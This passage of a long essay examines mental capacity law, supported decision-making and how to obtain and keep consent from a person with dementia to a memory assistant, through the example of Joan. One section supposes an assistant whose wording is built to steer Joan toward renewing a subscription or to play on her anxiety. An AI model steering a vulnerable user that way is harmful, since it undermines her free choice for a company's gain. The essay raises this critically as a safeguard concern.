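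Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official guidance, leaves most everyday assessments to whoever is caring for the person at the time. A relative doesn't need to be an expert, but must have taken reasonable steps and reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity. So if Ruth wants to switch the assistant back on, she may also be the one judging whether Joan is able to refuse it. Under the Code, relatives must not let their own wishes influence an assessment, and a conflict of interest may call for a professional.

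The government has not updated the Code since it was published in 2007. *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025) lists where later judgments have made it out of date. Assessors must now ask first whether the person can make the decision and, if not, whether an impairment is the reason. The relevant information can also include consequences for other people. To decide whether to let the assistant record her phone calls, Joan may therefore need to understand that it would also store Margaret's private remarks.

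Help with a decision can also turn into pressure. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) raises this worry about a bill that would allow assisted dying, where helping someone become able to decide could become helping her towards one answer. Ruth could do the same on a much smaller scale without noticing. If her one page on call recording gave four advantages and mentioned Margaret at the bottom, Joan might understand every word and still be steered.

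English best-interests decisions are closer to the committee's standard than the name suggests. The decision-maker must try to find out the person's past and present wishes, feelings and values, and involve her as much as possible. Ruck Keene and colleagues cite a Supreme Court ruling that the purpose is to see matters from the person's point of view. But the decision-maker may still weigh Joan's wishes against other factors and overrule them, which the committee would not allow.

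In 2026 the same court gave more weight to the views of people who fail the capacity test, at least on confinement. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) summarise the unanimous judgment in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*. Someone who lacks capacity to decide where to live can still consent to an arrangement that would otherwise deprive her of her liberty. She needs to be conscious of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her living circumstances and show that she accepts them. If she objects, that will usually count against finding that she consents.

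This respects what people say, but contented residents may now lose a safeguard. The court overruled its own 2014 decision, under which far more people in care counted as deprived of their liberty. The 2014 rule was broad partly to guarantee them regular reviews and an independent person to look after their interests. The court pointed out that people in care have other safeguards. The judgment's lower threshold applies to confinement, not to consent to an assistant, so it doesn't help show that Joan validly agreed to call recording when she was tired at five on Thursday.

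### Ireland, Australia and the United States

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, has three tiers of support:

- A decision-making assistant helps Joan obtain information, understand it and express her choice. Joan decides.
- A co-decision-maker decides jointly with her under a registered agreement, and has to go along with her wishes unless serious harm is foreseeable.
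- A decision-making representative decides for her. A court can appoint one when she could not decide even with a co-decision-maker.

Joan could appoint Ruth as her decision-making assistant now and make her a co-decision-maker later. This suits a gradual decline fairly well because Joan would not go straight from deciding alone to having no say. The third tier is still substitute decision-making, so Ireland and the committee still disagree, though less than before.

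In Victoria, the Guardianship and Administration Act 2019 lets the state's civil tribunal appoint a supportive guardian if the person consents and would have capacity with that support. The tribunal can appoint an ordinary guardian, who decides for the person, only if the person lacks capacity even with support and needs a guardian. It must also consider whether an informal arrangement would be enough. The guardian must give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as practicable, and may override them only to prevent serious harm. A missed dentist appointment would hardly justify a guardian forcing the assistant on Joan. Repeatedly taking a double dose of a dangerous medicine would be a stronger reason, unless a locked pillbox would solve the problem.

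Australia's federal Aged Care Act 2024 covers only decisions about aged care services. It presumes that older people can make their own decisions and lets them have registered supporters. A supporter can help someone obtain and use information about her care, but registration gives no power to decide for her. Supporters must follow the person's will and preferences and avoid or manage conflicts of interest. If Joan lived in Melbourne, Ruth could be her registered supporter with the aged care system and still have no authority over the assistant.

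The United States has no single law on the subject. Many states recognise supported decision-making agreements, in which a person names trusted supporters to help her get information, understand it and communicate a decision. In *Decision-Making Supports and Cognitive Decline*, Diller (2025) says supported decision-making has promise for people with dementia, but these agreements don't fully fit their circumstances. One likely reason is that an agreement describes the help a person needs when she signs it. She will later need more help, and may be less able to notice if a supporter stops following her wishes. Diller proposes a wider range of supports, including planning that starts from the person's values and combines supported decision-making with advance directives (instructions for when the person has lost capacity). She also wants better services to steer families away from guardianship.

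### A widow in Ontario

*D.R. v. A.R.* (2026), a decision of the Ontario Superior Court, shows how much can depend on whether a judge takes into account the help a person receives. A.R. was an elderly widow who had inherited property and companies worth tens of millions of dollars, which her husband had largely managed. The day before he died, she gave one of their sons full control of a company whose main asset was a court judgment worth tens of millions more. Three people held a power of attorney to manage her property: a tax adviser, another of her children and that child's spouse. They asked the court to appoint a guardian. A.R. opposed them and wanted to revoke the power of attorney.

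McCarthy Tétrault's *When Guardianship Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes three capacity assessments of one woman. The doctor who carried out the first two found her "clearly incapable of managing her own property" and extremely vulnerable to influence, though she knew she needed independent advice. A second doctor found that she was generally aware of what she owned and recognised her limitations. Both thought she was at risk of financial abuse if she had to make complex decisions without help.

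The court refused to appoint a guardian. Ontario law forbids an appointment if a less restrictive alternative can meet the need without a finding of incapacity, and the judge decided that assistance with business, legal and financial matters was such an alternative. With help, A.R. could process, retain and express the information she needed. She also understood what the power of attorney was and was capable of revoking it.

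Bechai (2026), in *Assisted Decision-Making Under the SDA and Thoughts on Legal Counsel's Role*, says that Ontario law had seemed to recognise only capable and incapable people. But in All About Estates' *Mild Cognitive Impairment and Supported Decision-Making*, the geriatric psychiatrist Richard Shulman points to an earlier Ontario case, *Re Koch* (1997), in which the court held that someone can have capacity if she can carry out her decisions with other people's help. Shulman describes A.R.'s impairment as mild, while Bechai describes it as moderate.

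The result respects A.R.'s wishes, but how well it works depends on who helps her. She can afford lawyers and accountants, who have professional duties of their own, and Joan has Ruth to help her. Shulman worries that a supporter could exploit a vulnerable person's trust, or keep helping her to "decide" after she has lost capacity. He suggests that to have capacity with support, a person must be able to recognize for herself that she needs help, as A.R. did. Some people who overestimate their own memory would fail this test. A memory assistant could also make the test harder to apply, because if it offers help before Joan asks, nobody will find out whether she knew she needed it.

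### Does information held in a device count?

Joan has most trouble with the part of England's mental capacity test that requires her to retain information. The assistant could have stored Ruth's explanation on Thursday afternoon and repeated any part on request, but it is unclear whether that would count as Joan retaining it.

Under section 3(3) of the Act, someone who can retain the information "for a short period only" can still have capacity, so Joan's refusal on Friday still counted on Saturday. But the subsection doesn't help her on Thursday, when she forgot the information before she could use it.

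The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* says that the person must hold the information in her mind long enough to make an effective decision. The same paragraph says that notebooks, photographs, posters, videos and voice recorders can help people "record and retain" information. One could read this as allowing the device to retain the information for the person, and the duty to take all practicable steps to help Joan supports this reading.

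That reading probably goes too far. The Code treats the recorder as an aid for someone who still has to hold the information in her mind. The Act also requires her to use or weigh the information, which she can't do if it stays in the device. On the more natural reading, a device may repeat the information to Joan as often as she likes, but she must then be able to retain enough of it to decide.

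Suppose on Friday the assistant shows Joan the page about call recording. She reads it twice, explains in her own words that the company would store what Margaret tells her, and refuses. The device has helped her retain the information, and she has capacity. If an assessor asks for her reasons and Joan tells the assistant to answer for her, its answer does not show what she can retain, even if it accurately repeats what she said last week. The Code warns assessors that agreeing with a proposal does not necessarily show capacity, and advises them to avoid yes-or-no questions.

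The difficult case is in between, where Joan may be able to keep two points in mind while she looks up the other two on the page. There is a good argument for counting this, because even people with excellent memories choose a mortgage with the figures in front of them and aren't expected to recite them. NHS England's *How to undertake the 2 stage test* (2025) is somewhat stricter. It allows gentle prompts, but not so many that they compromise the person's ability to show that she can recall the core information independently. On that approach, Joan would need to remember the gist, that the company would keep her calls and Margaret's words with them, but could look up the details on the page.

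In the Code's example, Walter, who has dementia, can't always remember his great-grandchildren's names but recognises them in photographs. His solicitor finds that he has capacity to buy investments for them despite his poor short-term memory. Forgetting names therefore need not rule out capacity, but the example doesn't include how much of the solicitor's explanation Walter could recall or whether he needed notes to follow it.

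Assessors can still rely on the passage about notebooks and recorders, because Ruck Keene and colleagues do not include it in their list of outdated passages. But the passage is guidance, and the Act itself doesn't mention devices. Unlike a voice recorder, a memory assistant may select and reword what somebody said. If its summary leaves out the part about Margaret, Joan may retain the whole summary and still lack the relevant information. It is safer for the assessor to check one fixed version of the explanation and let Joan replay it than for her to ask the assistant for a new summary each time.

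Helping a person retain information won't always give them the capacity to decide. Ruck Keene and colleagues report that courts have also found people unable to communicate a decision because they could not express a stable preference. If Joan reads the same page three times and gives a different answer each time, she may still be unable to decide, even though the assistant has kept the information available to her.

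The same paper quotes a 2025 judgment, *Calderdale v LS*, on the limits of support. The judge thought that a decision lacks self-determination if the person has the capacity to make it only within a continuous and largely compulsory framework of protections and restrictions. An assistant that Joan chose and can switch off is nothing like that framework, but it would come uncomfortably close if her family prevented her from switching it off and it repeated their arguments whenever she hesitated.

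### Can software be a supporter?

An assistant that helps Joan retain information can be part of the support she receives, because the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities uses "support" broadly enough to cover accessible information and new methods of communication. Being her supporter in law requires more, because other people have to recognise the role. In Ireland, a decision-making assistant must be an adult, which rules software out. Laws can change, though, so it still matters whether software could do what the law expects of a supporter.

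Joan can choose an assistant, just as she can choose Ruth. But Ruth will be much the same person next month, while the company could replace the language model behind the assistant overnight. Joan would then have a supporter she never chose, with the same name and voice as the one she did choose.

Loyalty is a harder requirement to meet. A supporter has to put Joan's will and preferences ahead of what anyone else thinks is good for her. Developers can design an assistant to follow her instructions, and testers can measure how often it does. It may do so more reliably than some relatives, but it does not owe her a duty to do so. The software has no interests that could conflict with hers, but the company does. Joan might ask the assistant whether to renew her subscription or go back to the paper calendar, and the company earns money only if she renews.

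Ruth has conflicts of interest too. She may inherit the house, and she would sleep better with the assistant switched on. Joan can allow for these conflicts, and a court could ask about them, but a commercial preference built into the assistant's wording would be much harder for Joan to detect.

The law on undue influence may not cover it either. The committee looks for signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the person and her supporter. An assistant designed to play on Joan's anxiety about being alone might well count as undue influence. An ordinary summarising error that left out an option would not, although it could give Joan the same wrong impression. If Ruth could edit the record, she could also influence Joan by, for instance, deleting what Joan said last month about disliking the assistant. Ruth would be responsible, but Joan might never find out.

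The case for software as a supporter is weakest on accountability. The committee wants outsiders to be able to verify who a supporter is and to challenge what the supporter does. Margaret could tell a court that Ruth was ignoring Joan's wishes, and Ruth would have to answer for it, which software can't do. The company can be liable for a faulty product, but a product can work as designed and still give Joan the wrong help on a particular afternoon. Software does have the advantage that, if the assistant keeps a log, a court can read exactly what it told Joan, whereas nobody has a transcript of Ruth's advice.

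The committee would give Joan the right to remove the assistant at any time by switching it off. But she has to remember that she can, and how, and she may be relying on the assistant for that kind of memory.

For now it makes more sense to treat the assistant as a tool and give the legal role of supporter to a person. Joan could name Ruth, or Margaret if she trusts her more. The supporter could use the record to find what the doctor said, go through it with Joan and check anything that sounded odd. If the assistant had left out an option, the supporter might notice and would have a duty to correct it. This arrangement needs no new kind of legal person, but it gives the supporter a reason to see parts of the record that Joan might prefer to keep private. It also fails if the supporter only reads out the assistant's answers.

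It also offers little to someone who has no Ruth or Margaret. The committee says governments must help isolated people find support, but few people can count on that yet. An isolated person can still use a memory assistant as she would a notebook, without it having any legal authority. She would also be especially easy to steer, with nobody nearby to notice. The law could protect her by giving the company some of a supporter's duties without recognising the software as her supporter. For example, the company might have to disclose what it stands to gain from her choices and never let that shape the assistant's answers.

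## Obtaining consent from someone with impaired memory

Whichever country Joan lives in, somebody has to explain the assistant to her and find out whether she can decide about it before anyone switches it on. Her diagnosis doesn't settle whether she can. In *Multimedia Aided Consent for Alzheimer’s Disease Research*, Palmer, Harmell and colleagues (2018) classed 31% of people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease as capable of consenting to a hypothetical drug trial after an ordinary explanation of it. Alzforum's *AD Research Participation* reports a study in which 16 of 40 people with only mild cognitive impairment could not consent to a similar trial.

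A doctor's general impression is not a reliable guide to whether someone can consent. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes five physicians who watched videotaped capacity assessments and agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. Agreement became moderate once physicians had specific legal standards to apply. Appelbaum recommends using a structured set of questions, the most widely used of which is the MacArthur interview.

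### The four abilities and how the interview scores them

The MacArthur interview has one version for treatment decisions and another for joining research. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997), in *The MacCAT-T*, tested the treatment version on 40 people in hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 people without mental illness. It takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer explains the person's own situation in short parts and asks questions that cover four abilities:

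- **Understanding** (0–6 points): can she explain in her own words what is wrong, what is on offer, and its benefits and risks?
- **Appreciation** (0–4): does she accept that this information is about her, and that the treatment might do her some good?
- **Reasoning** (0–8): can she compare the options, work out how each would affect her daily life, and reach a choice that follows from her own reasons?
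- **Expressing a choice** (0–2): can she say clearly what she wants?

Each answer earns 2 points if adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate. The reasoning score depends on how she reaches her choice, so she can get full marks for a decision the interviewer thinks is foolish.

The treatment version has no total score and no validated pass mark. The interviewer has to make a judgement from the scores and everything else known about the person. Adding up the scores would be misleading because excellent reasoning can't make up for a mistaken belief about the device, such as thinking the microphone is a radio.

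The research version, which has different scales, does have published cut-offs. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, Kim and colleagues (2001) asked three psychiatrists to judge recorded interviews, then identified the scores that best matched their verdicts: 18 out of 26 for understanding, 5 out of 6 for appreciation and 6 out of 8 for reasoning. Palmer and colleagues later used 20.5 for understanding alone. Kim and colleagues warn against applying their cut-offs mechanically, because they came from one fairly low-risk hypothetical drug trial. The cut-offs should not be used to judge whether someone can consent to a memory assistant.

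The interview also relies heavily on talking. *The Role of Different Aspects of Communication Behavior* criticises the treatment version because it often rates people with dementia as lacking capacity when their real difficulty is verbal. This matters even more when a stroke has damaged a person's speech. Appelbaum notes that answers don't have to be verbal, so a person could point to a picture or show the interviewer how to switch the device off.

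### Whether support changes the result

*A memory and organizational aid improves Alzheimer disease research consent capacity* (Rubright and colleagues, 2010) reports the most encouraging trial, in which people with Alzheimer's disease were randomly assigned to a standard consent process or to the same process with a one-page summary of the main facts, written for a reading age of about 12. Three psychiatrists read the interview transcripts, and a participant counted as capable if at least two of them judged so. According to Palmer and colleagues, 48% of the people given the summary were judged capable, against 18% of those without it. The summary improved understanding but had no effect on appreciation or reasoning.

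Palmer and colleagues found less benefit from more elaborate help in a trial of 114 people with Alzheimer's disease. Some heard a researcher read through a consent form and answer questions. The others also watched short videos and used teach-back, explaining each part in their own words while the researcher corrected mistakes, with up to three attempts. Even then, 33 of the 50 people in this group fell short of full marks on at least one of five basic points. In the final assessment, 46% of the teach-back group were judged capable of consenting, compared with 31% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial could also have missed a useful benefit, because a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 percentage points worse to 33 points better.

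The sheet of paper may have done better than the video because, as Palmer and colleagues point out, Rubright's participants could keep it while they answered questions. People with Alzheimer's disease may forget new information as soon as their attention moves on, however well they were taught it. Neither trial compared keeping the information with only seeing it, but this is the most plausible explanation, and letting someone keep a page is easy.

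An earlier trial by Mittal and colleagues, which Palmer and colleagues summarise, compared a slideshow with a written form that had the key points in bold. Neither worked clearly better for the 35 participants, who had Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Nobody in the trial went through an ordinary consent process, so it can't show whether either method helped.

Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) used the treatment version in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*. The 30 patients scored an average of 5.08 out of 6 on understanding, and 30 healthy people scored 5.50. The researchers showed about half the patients a brain scan, a diagram of what a drug does and the drug in its box. These patients scored slightly lower than the others (4.85 against 5.27), but the groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance, and the study could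 easily have missed a real benefit. Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the scan and diagram were distracting or too hard to follow. Patients who tried the aids beforehand had all called them helpful, which is a reason not to choose an aid by asking whether people like it.

A company might want its assistant to explain itself and collect the user's consent on the screen. McCormack, Wylie and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, tested something similar with 89 people who had fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. About half, chosen at random, learned about a hypothetical drug trial from an animated guide on a tablet and sorted possible reasons for and against joining. The rest went through a paper form with a researcher. Overall, the tablet group did no better than the paper group. Among participants with higher IQs, the tablet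 improved understanding but not appreciation or reasoning. Fragile X is very different from dementia, but the result gives no reason to use an on-screen explanation instead of a person with a paper form.

One study goes against this pattern. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a systematic review, describes how Chang and Bourgeois asked 100 care facility residents with dementia to consider imaginary decisions about a feeding tube and a drug with side effects. Their average score was 84.3 with pictures and short sentences, and 49.1 with speech alone. Judges scored them on all four abilities, so the aids may have improved more than understanding. Simple pictures are worth trying, but the difference is over four standard deviations, so much larger than anything in the randomised trials that other researchers should repeat the study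 before anyone relies on it.

A German project called DECIDE is testing whether a change of location, rather than of materials, helps people with dementia make decisions. *Project DECIDE, part II* (Florack, Abele and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to interview 80 people with dementia once at home and once in a memory clinic, in random order, about making an advance directive. The researchers expected familiar surroundings to reduce anxiety and mental effort, and so to improve reasoning in particular. Recruitment was due to end by March 2024, but the results do not seem to have been published. Talking to Joan at home would also let her see where the microphone would go.

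### Knowing the facts and seeing that they apply

Suppose Joan has a page in front of her that includes the sentence "The assistant sometimes gets things wrong." When the interviewer asks whether the assistant can make mistakes, Joan says yes, it might mishear people, and she gets full marks for understanding. The interviewer then asks what would happen if it told her the wrong dose, and Joan replies that she would know.

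She has the fact but doesn't see what it means for someone with her memory. Improving the page won't help much, because it already includes the fact. Memory aids can make up for forgotten information, but in most of these trials they unsurprisingly did not measurably improve appreciation.

Unawareness of memory loss is probably common among the people who would use a memory assistant. Cosentino, Metcalfe and colleagues, in *Memory Awareness Influences Everyday Decision Making Capacity about Medication Management*, studied 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and classed 55% of them as unaware of their memory loss. Someone who thinks her memory is fine will have trouble understanding what the assistant is for, and more trouble understanding why she wouldn't notice its mistakes.

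The patients in Vossberg's study had little trouble with appreciation, scoring 3.97 out of 4, but they were discussing a hypothetical treatment, and more than half were university graduates. Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, interviewed 76 Japanese patients who were actually deciding whether to take a dementia drug. These patients averaged 2.7 out of 4 on appreciation and 3.7 out of 8 on reasoning. They had less education than Vossberg's patients, and some had moderate dementia, so facing a real decision may explain only part of the difference.

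The same patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice, but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the drug's benefits and risks. Because people can state a choice clearly without understanding it, a firm yes is weak evidence of consent. A ticked box is also weak evidence, particularly if Ruth was holding the phone when it was ticked.

### What Joan needs to know

Before Joan agrees to a memory assistant, she should understand five facts about it. For each fact, the interviewer needs one question about the fact itself and another about Joan's own life.

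| What she needs to know | A question about the fact | A question about her own life |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | What will it pick up in this room? | What do you talk about here that you wouldn't want kept? |
| Who can see the record | Who can look at it besides you? | Would you mind Ruth reading what you told the doctor? |
| That it makes mistakes | Can it be wrong? | If it gave you the wrong dose, how would you find out? |
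| How to stop it | Can you show me how to turn it off? | When might you want to, and what would remind you how? |
| What happens if it ends | Where does the record go if the company closes? | What would you do about your pills the next morning? |

The answers have to be specific to the product. If Joan hears that her data may be shared with "Ruth, and two people at the company who fix faults" rather than with "trusted partners", she can have an opinion about it. If the company can't provide an answer that specific, that is also useful for the interviewer to know.

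Joan should also make a separate choice about each function. She may be happy with pill reminders, willing to record her doctor, and horrified by a microphone that is on all day. If she can only accept or refuse the whole assistant, she has to give up the reminders to keep her privacy. Her choices should cover at least reminders, recording appointments, recording at home, drawing conclusions about her habits, and letting someone else look at the record.

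Separate choices can also be held to different standards. Appelbaum supports requiring greater decision-making ability when a bad decision would have worse consequences, though he notes that some commentators object. Awkwardly, this means a person could be capable of agreeing to something but not of refusing it. That is less of a problem with a memory assistant than with surgery. Joan needs to understand very little to accept a beep at eight o'clock, but much more to let a company keep everything she says in her kitchen. Refusing either usually leaves her no worse off than before, so there is seldom a good reason to question her refusal.

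### How to run the conversation

Five functions and five facts are too much to explain in one morning. *Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia* (Wied, Haberstroh and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with a consent procedure for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord. The researchers first used a single list of keywords, but patients felt overwhelmed and kept searching it for the right word. So the researchers split it into three lists and put only one on the table at a time. They also used short sentences, a quiet room without a telephone, and regular breaks. The procedure is a sensible model, although the final group had only ten people and the researchers had not yet tested whether it improves consent.

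The interviewer should settle the decision about reminders with Joan first, and move on to recording only if she is still fresh. The morning is better than five o'clock, when she is tired. She should have the page several days in advance. *Comparing in-person and remote consent of people with dementia* describes how researchers began offering the full information before their visits because going through it all in one meeting was a burden. Wied and colleagues mostly left the signature until later, so that people could reread the page and talk it over. Joan should have that time too, because nothing about a memory assistant is urgent enough to justify skipping it.

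After each part, the interviewer asks Joan to explain it back. If she gets it wrong, the interviewer repeats the explanation in the same words and lets her try again. Joan keeps the page throughout, but it helps to ask for the gist once before she looks at it, because some assessors will want to know what she can hold in mind unaided. Wied and colleagues also gave people cards with the benefits and risks of the procedure, asked them to sort the cards by importance, and then asked them to explain the important ones. This is a good way to ask about reasoning without making it feel like an exam. If Joan puts "Ruth can look at it" among the important cards, the interviewer still has to ask whether she sees that as a benefit or a risk.

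Joan should have a supporter with her who gains nothing if she consents. That rules out anyone from the company, and Ruth is a doubtful choice because she would sleep better with the assistant switched on. A stranger would be more independent but might make Joan nervous. In Kato's study, patients with anxiety scored about a point lower on appreciation (1.9 against 2.9), though this doesn't prove that anxiety caused the difference. Appelbaum suggests bringing in a trusted confidant when fear interferes. Margaret would be a good supporter for most of the assistant's functions, but somebody else should help with call recording because she has her own reasons to dislike it.

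### Joan's interview

Suppose a psychologist from the memory clinic visits Joan at ten on a Tuesday for the first conversation, before Joan has used the assistant. Margaret sits beside Joan, who has had the page for a week.

Discussing the reminders takes ten minutes. Joan explains that the phone will beep at eight, that she can ignore it, and that she wants it because she missed two pills last week. The psychologist is satisfied that she can make this decision.

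After a break they discuss recording her medical appointments. The psychologist has adapted the questions in the treatment version and kept its scales.

| Ability | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (0–6) | 5 | 5 |
| Appreciation (0–4) | 2 | 3 |
| Reasoning (0–8) | 5 | 6 |
| Expressing a choice (0–2) | 2 | 2 |

On the first visit, Joan knows what the assistant would record and who could listen. She loses a point because she can't say what would happen to the recordings if the company closed, even with the page in front of her. She reasons decently, comparing the assistant with taking Ruth along and saying that Ruth argues with the doctor. But she scores only 1 out of 2 on each part of appreciation, because she says she is no more forgetful than anyone else her age and would notice if the assistant got something wrong.

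The psychologist has no cut-off score for deciding whether this is enough. A total of 14 out of 20 would hide the fact that the points Joan lost concern the risk most likely to hurt her, which is that she will act on a wrong answer about her medication. So the psychologist switches on the reminders, leaves recording off and arranges to return the following week. Appelbaum advises evaluating someone at least twice, at different times, where possible, before concluding that they lack capacity.

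Joan already has the facts by the second visit, so she needs a different kind of help. With her permission, the psychologist records a short conversation about an imaginary appointment. Twenty minutes later, she tells Joan that one of three answers about the conversation is wrong, then plays all three. Joan can't tell which is wrong until she hears the original recording. She is annoyed, and says she had better ring the surgery before she changes any tablets. The psychologist asks the questions again while Joan still remembers what happened.

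No trial has shown that a demonstration like this improves appreciation, and Joan may have forgotten it by the weekend. But in her answer she now connects the assistant's mistakes with her own memory and gives a reasonable plan. The psychologist judges that Joan can consent to recording her appointments. The psychologist writes down Joan's decision and reasons in Joan's own words, and adds "ring the surgery before changing tablets" to the page.

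Joan has more trouble deciding about recording at home. She says yes, then no when she thinks of Margaret's visits, then yes again because Ruth would like it. Appelbaum notes that frequent reversals may indicate a lack of capacity. They can also mean that someone finds a decision hard, so the psychologist leaves recording off and offers to discuss it again after Joan has used the other functions for a month.

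### After a partial pass

Wied and colleagues distinguish three results of support: the person can now decide, she has improved but needs more or different help, or the help has made no difference. Joan reached the first result for appointments and the second for recording at home. A partial pass shows what kind of help to try next. Someone who scores low on understanding needs fewer facts, simpler words or a page to keep. If appreciation is the problem, an example from the person's own week will probably help more than another explanation. For someone who can't settle on a choice, it may be enough to wait, or to ask when nobody she wants to please is in the room.

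If a second or third attempt to obtain consent fails, the function can normally stay off. If leaving it off would do real harm, for instance because a man with a brain injury keeps taking double doses and simpler aids have failed, somebody else may have to decide under the local law. He may still be able to make part of the decision himself. Palmer and colleagues suggest that some people who can't consent to a particular trial could still choose who should decide for them, or show by their words and behaviour whether they are willing to take part. The same man might be unable to weigh up a recording system but still know that he trusts his brother more than his wife.

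## Keeping consent valid as the person forgets and changes

Joan could not settle on an answer about recording at home, so the psychologist left recording off. Suppose the psychologist returns in January, and this time Joan says yes and sticks to it. She hates ringing Ruth five times a day about things she has forgotten, and would rather have a kitchen microphone that records all day, except when Margaret visits. She answers the psychologist's questions well, and the recording begins.

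By November Joan's memory is worse and she doesn't remember agreeing. Two or three times a week she notices the light on the device, gets angry and says nobody asked her. Ten minutes later she has forgotten the light and asks the assistant what the plumber said about the boiler, which it can answer only because it was recording.

Forgetting an agreement doesn't cancel it. *Participation of persons living with dementia in research* describes a man who at times forgot that he had agreed to an interview and seemed to mistake it for a memory test. The researchers thought his decision could still be valid, partly because he had happily told his daughter about it and thanked the interviewer afterwards. By the same reasoning, Joan's refusal of call recording still counted after she forgot it, although Joan, unlike the man, is not content with what is happening to her.

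The first step in November is therefore to repeat the capacity interview. If Joan can still make this decision with help, her objection withdraws her consent and the recording stops, however good her reasons for agreeing were in January. But suppose she loses the thread after two sentences on several mornings, and so can't make the decision even with help. Someone then has to decide whether her January consent or her November objection should carry more weight. Philosophers have argued about that kind of question for more than thirty years.

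### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life a good one. He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer do that, so in his view respecting her autonomy means following what she decided while she still could. He calls this precedent autonomy.

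Dworkin's example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that she had earlier signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness. He concludes that treating her would violate her autonomy, but allows that there might be other good reasons to treat her.

On this view, Joan's decision in January governs, and her anger in November is something to soothe. But Dworkin gives the earlier self this authority only once the person has lost the general ability to act from conviction, and Joan probably hasn't. His theory also protects convictions, not every instruction, and recording is only a means of serving Joan's wish not to lean on Ruth. If she has also believed all her life that conversations in the kitchen should stay private, his theory may count against the recording.

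The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people live by the kind of life plan Dworkin has in mind, since many take things as they come. They also sign directives without the information a doctor would have to give them before a treatment. In her view, decisions should serve the person's current interests, and Margo is enjoying her life.

Dresser's standard is Joan's present interests, which need not match what she says, so her objection doesn't settle the question. Joan is angry for a few minutes a week and gets dozens of useful answers. If the anger passes quickly and the answers spare her hours of worry, the standard could favour leaving the microphone on while she protests. One merit of the standard is that someone has to find out how long she stays upset and which answers she would miss. But someone applying it can dismiss "I won't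 be listened to in my own house" as a bad mood. It also leaves someone like Ruth to weigh Joan's anger against the benefits.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that people who lose track of their life story can still value things. Someone who values a thing, rather than just wanting it, thinks it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop. She may also feel pride or shame over it. None of this takes much memory. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who took pride in helping with a research project and dismissed his day centre's games as filler. People like him may need others to work out how to act on values that are still their own.

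For Jaworska, a lot depends on why Joan objects. If she thinks the light is a wiring fault, she is mistaken, and an explanation may be enough. If she says each time that people should be able to talk in their own kitchen, she is expressing a value, which deserves respect even though she can't follow a page about data storage.

Jaworska's view fits this case best, because people can find out what Joan values now by listening to her, and the answer doesn't depend on what she remembers. But it favours people who can explain what they value. A man who lost his speech to a stroke may hold the same value but be able to show it only by pushing the device away. Joan also still values not depending on Ruth, so two of her present values conflict. Before choosing between them, her helpers should look for an arrangement that respects both, such as recording only tradesmen and doctors.

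Glannon (2019), in *Agency, Identity and Dementia*, discusses the more radical question of whether a directive keeps its force if the patient is no longer the same person. That may be a fair question about the last stage of dementia, but it isn't a serious one about Joan, who in November still knows her sister, her house and her own opinions.

### Agreeing in advance to something unfamiliar

The missing information Dresser complains about is an especially serious problem with new technology. In a talk published by the University of Oxford, the ethics researcher Lyreskog applies the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience to dementia. Such an experience changes what a person values, and nobody can know beforehand what it is like. If dementia is a transformative experience, Joan could not have known in January what she would want in November. She also had to imagine living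 with a device she had never used, whose software the company could change.

Some evidence suggests that people find this hard. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) asked people with mild Alzheimer's disease about technologies they might use later. Some had trouble answering because they didn't feel they needed the technologies yet. Participants from 12 of the 29 pairs wanted more scenarios to help them picture the future. More scenarios may not solve the problem, because Alzheimer's disease often makes abstract thinking harder, and even healthy people are bad at predicting how they will feel.

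Still, the objection goes too far if it rules out all planning. It is a stronger objection to detailed instructions than to statements of what matters to the person. Joan couldn't know how she would experience the light, but she did know that she would put up with some nuisance to stay in her own house.

An advance directive for technology should therefore begin with the person's reasons and then cover what to do if she later objects. Joan might write that she wants recording so that she can stop ringing Ruth, and that someone should turn the recording off if it upsets her for more than a few days.

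Joan could also write the opposite instruction, to carry on whatever she says later. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. It should carry much less weight than an instruction to stop. Stopping by mistake would lose her some answers until someone switched the recording back on, but carrying on by mistake would leave her living every day with something she hates and can't get rid of.

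English law also gives some refusals more force than agreements. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a binding advance decision can only refuse medical treatment. Joan's written agreement to recording is evidence of her wishes, which a decision-maker must consider along with what she says now.

### Tools for planning ahead

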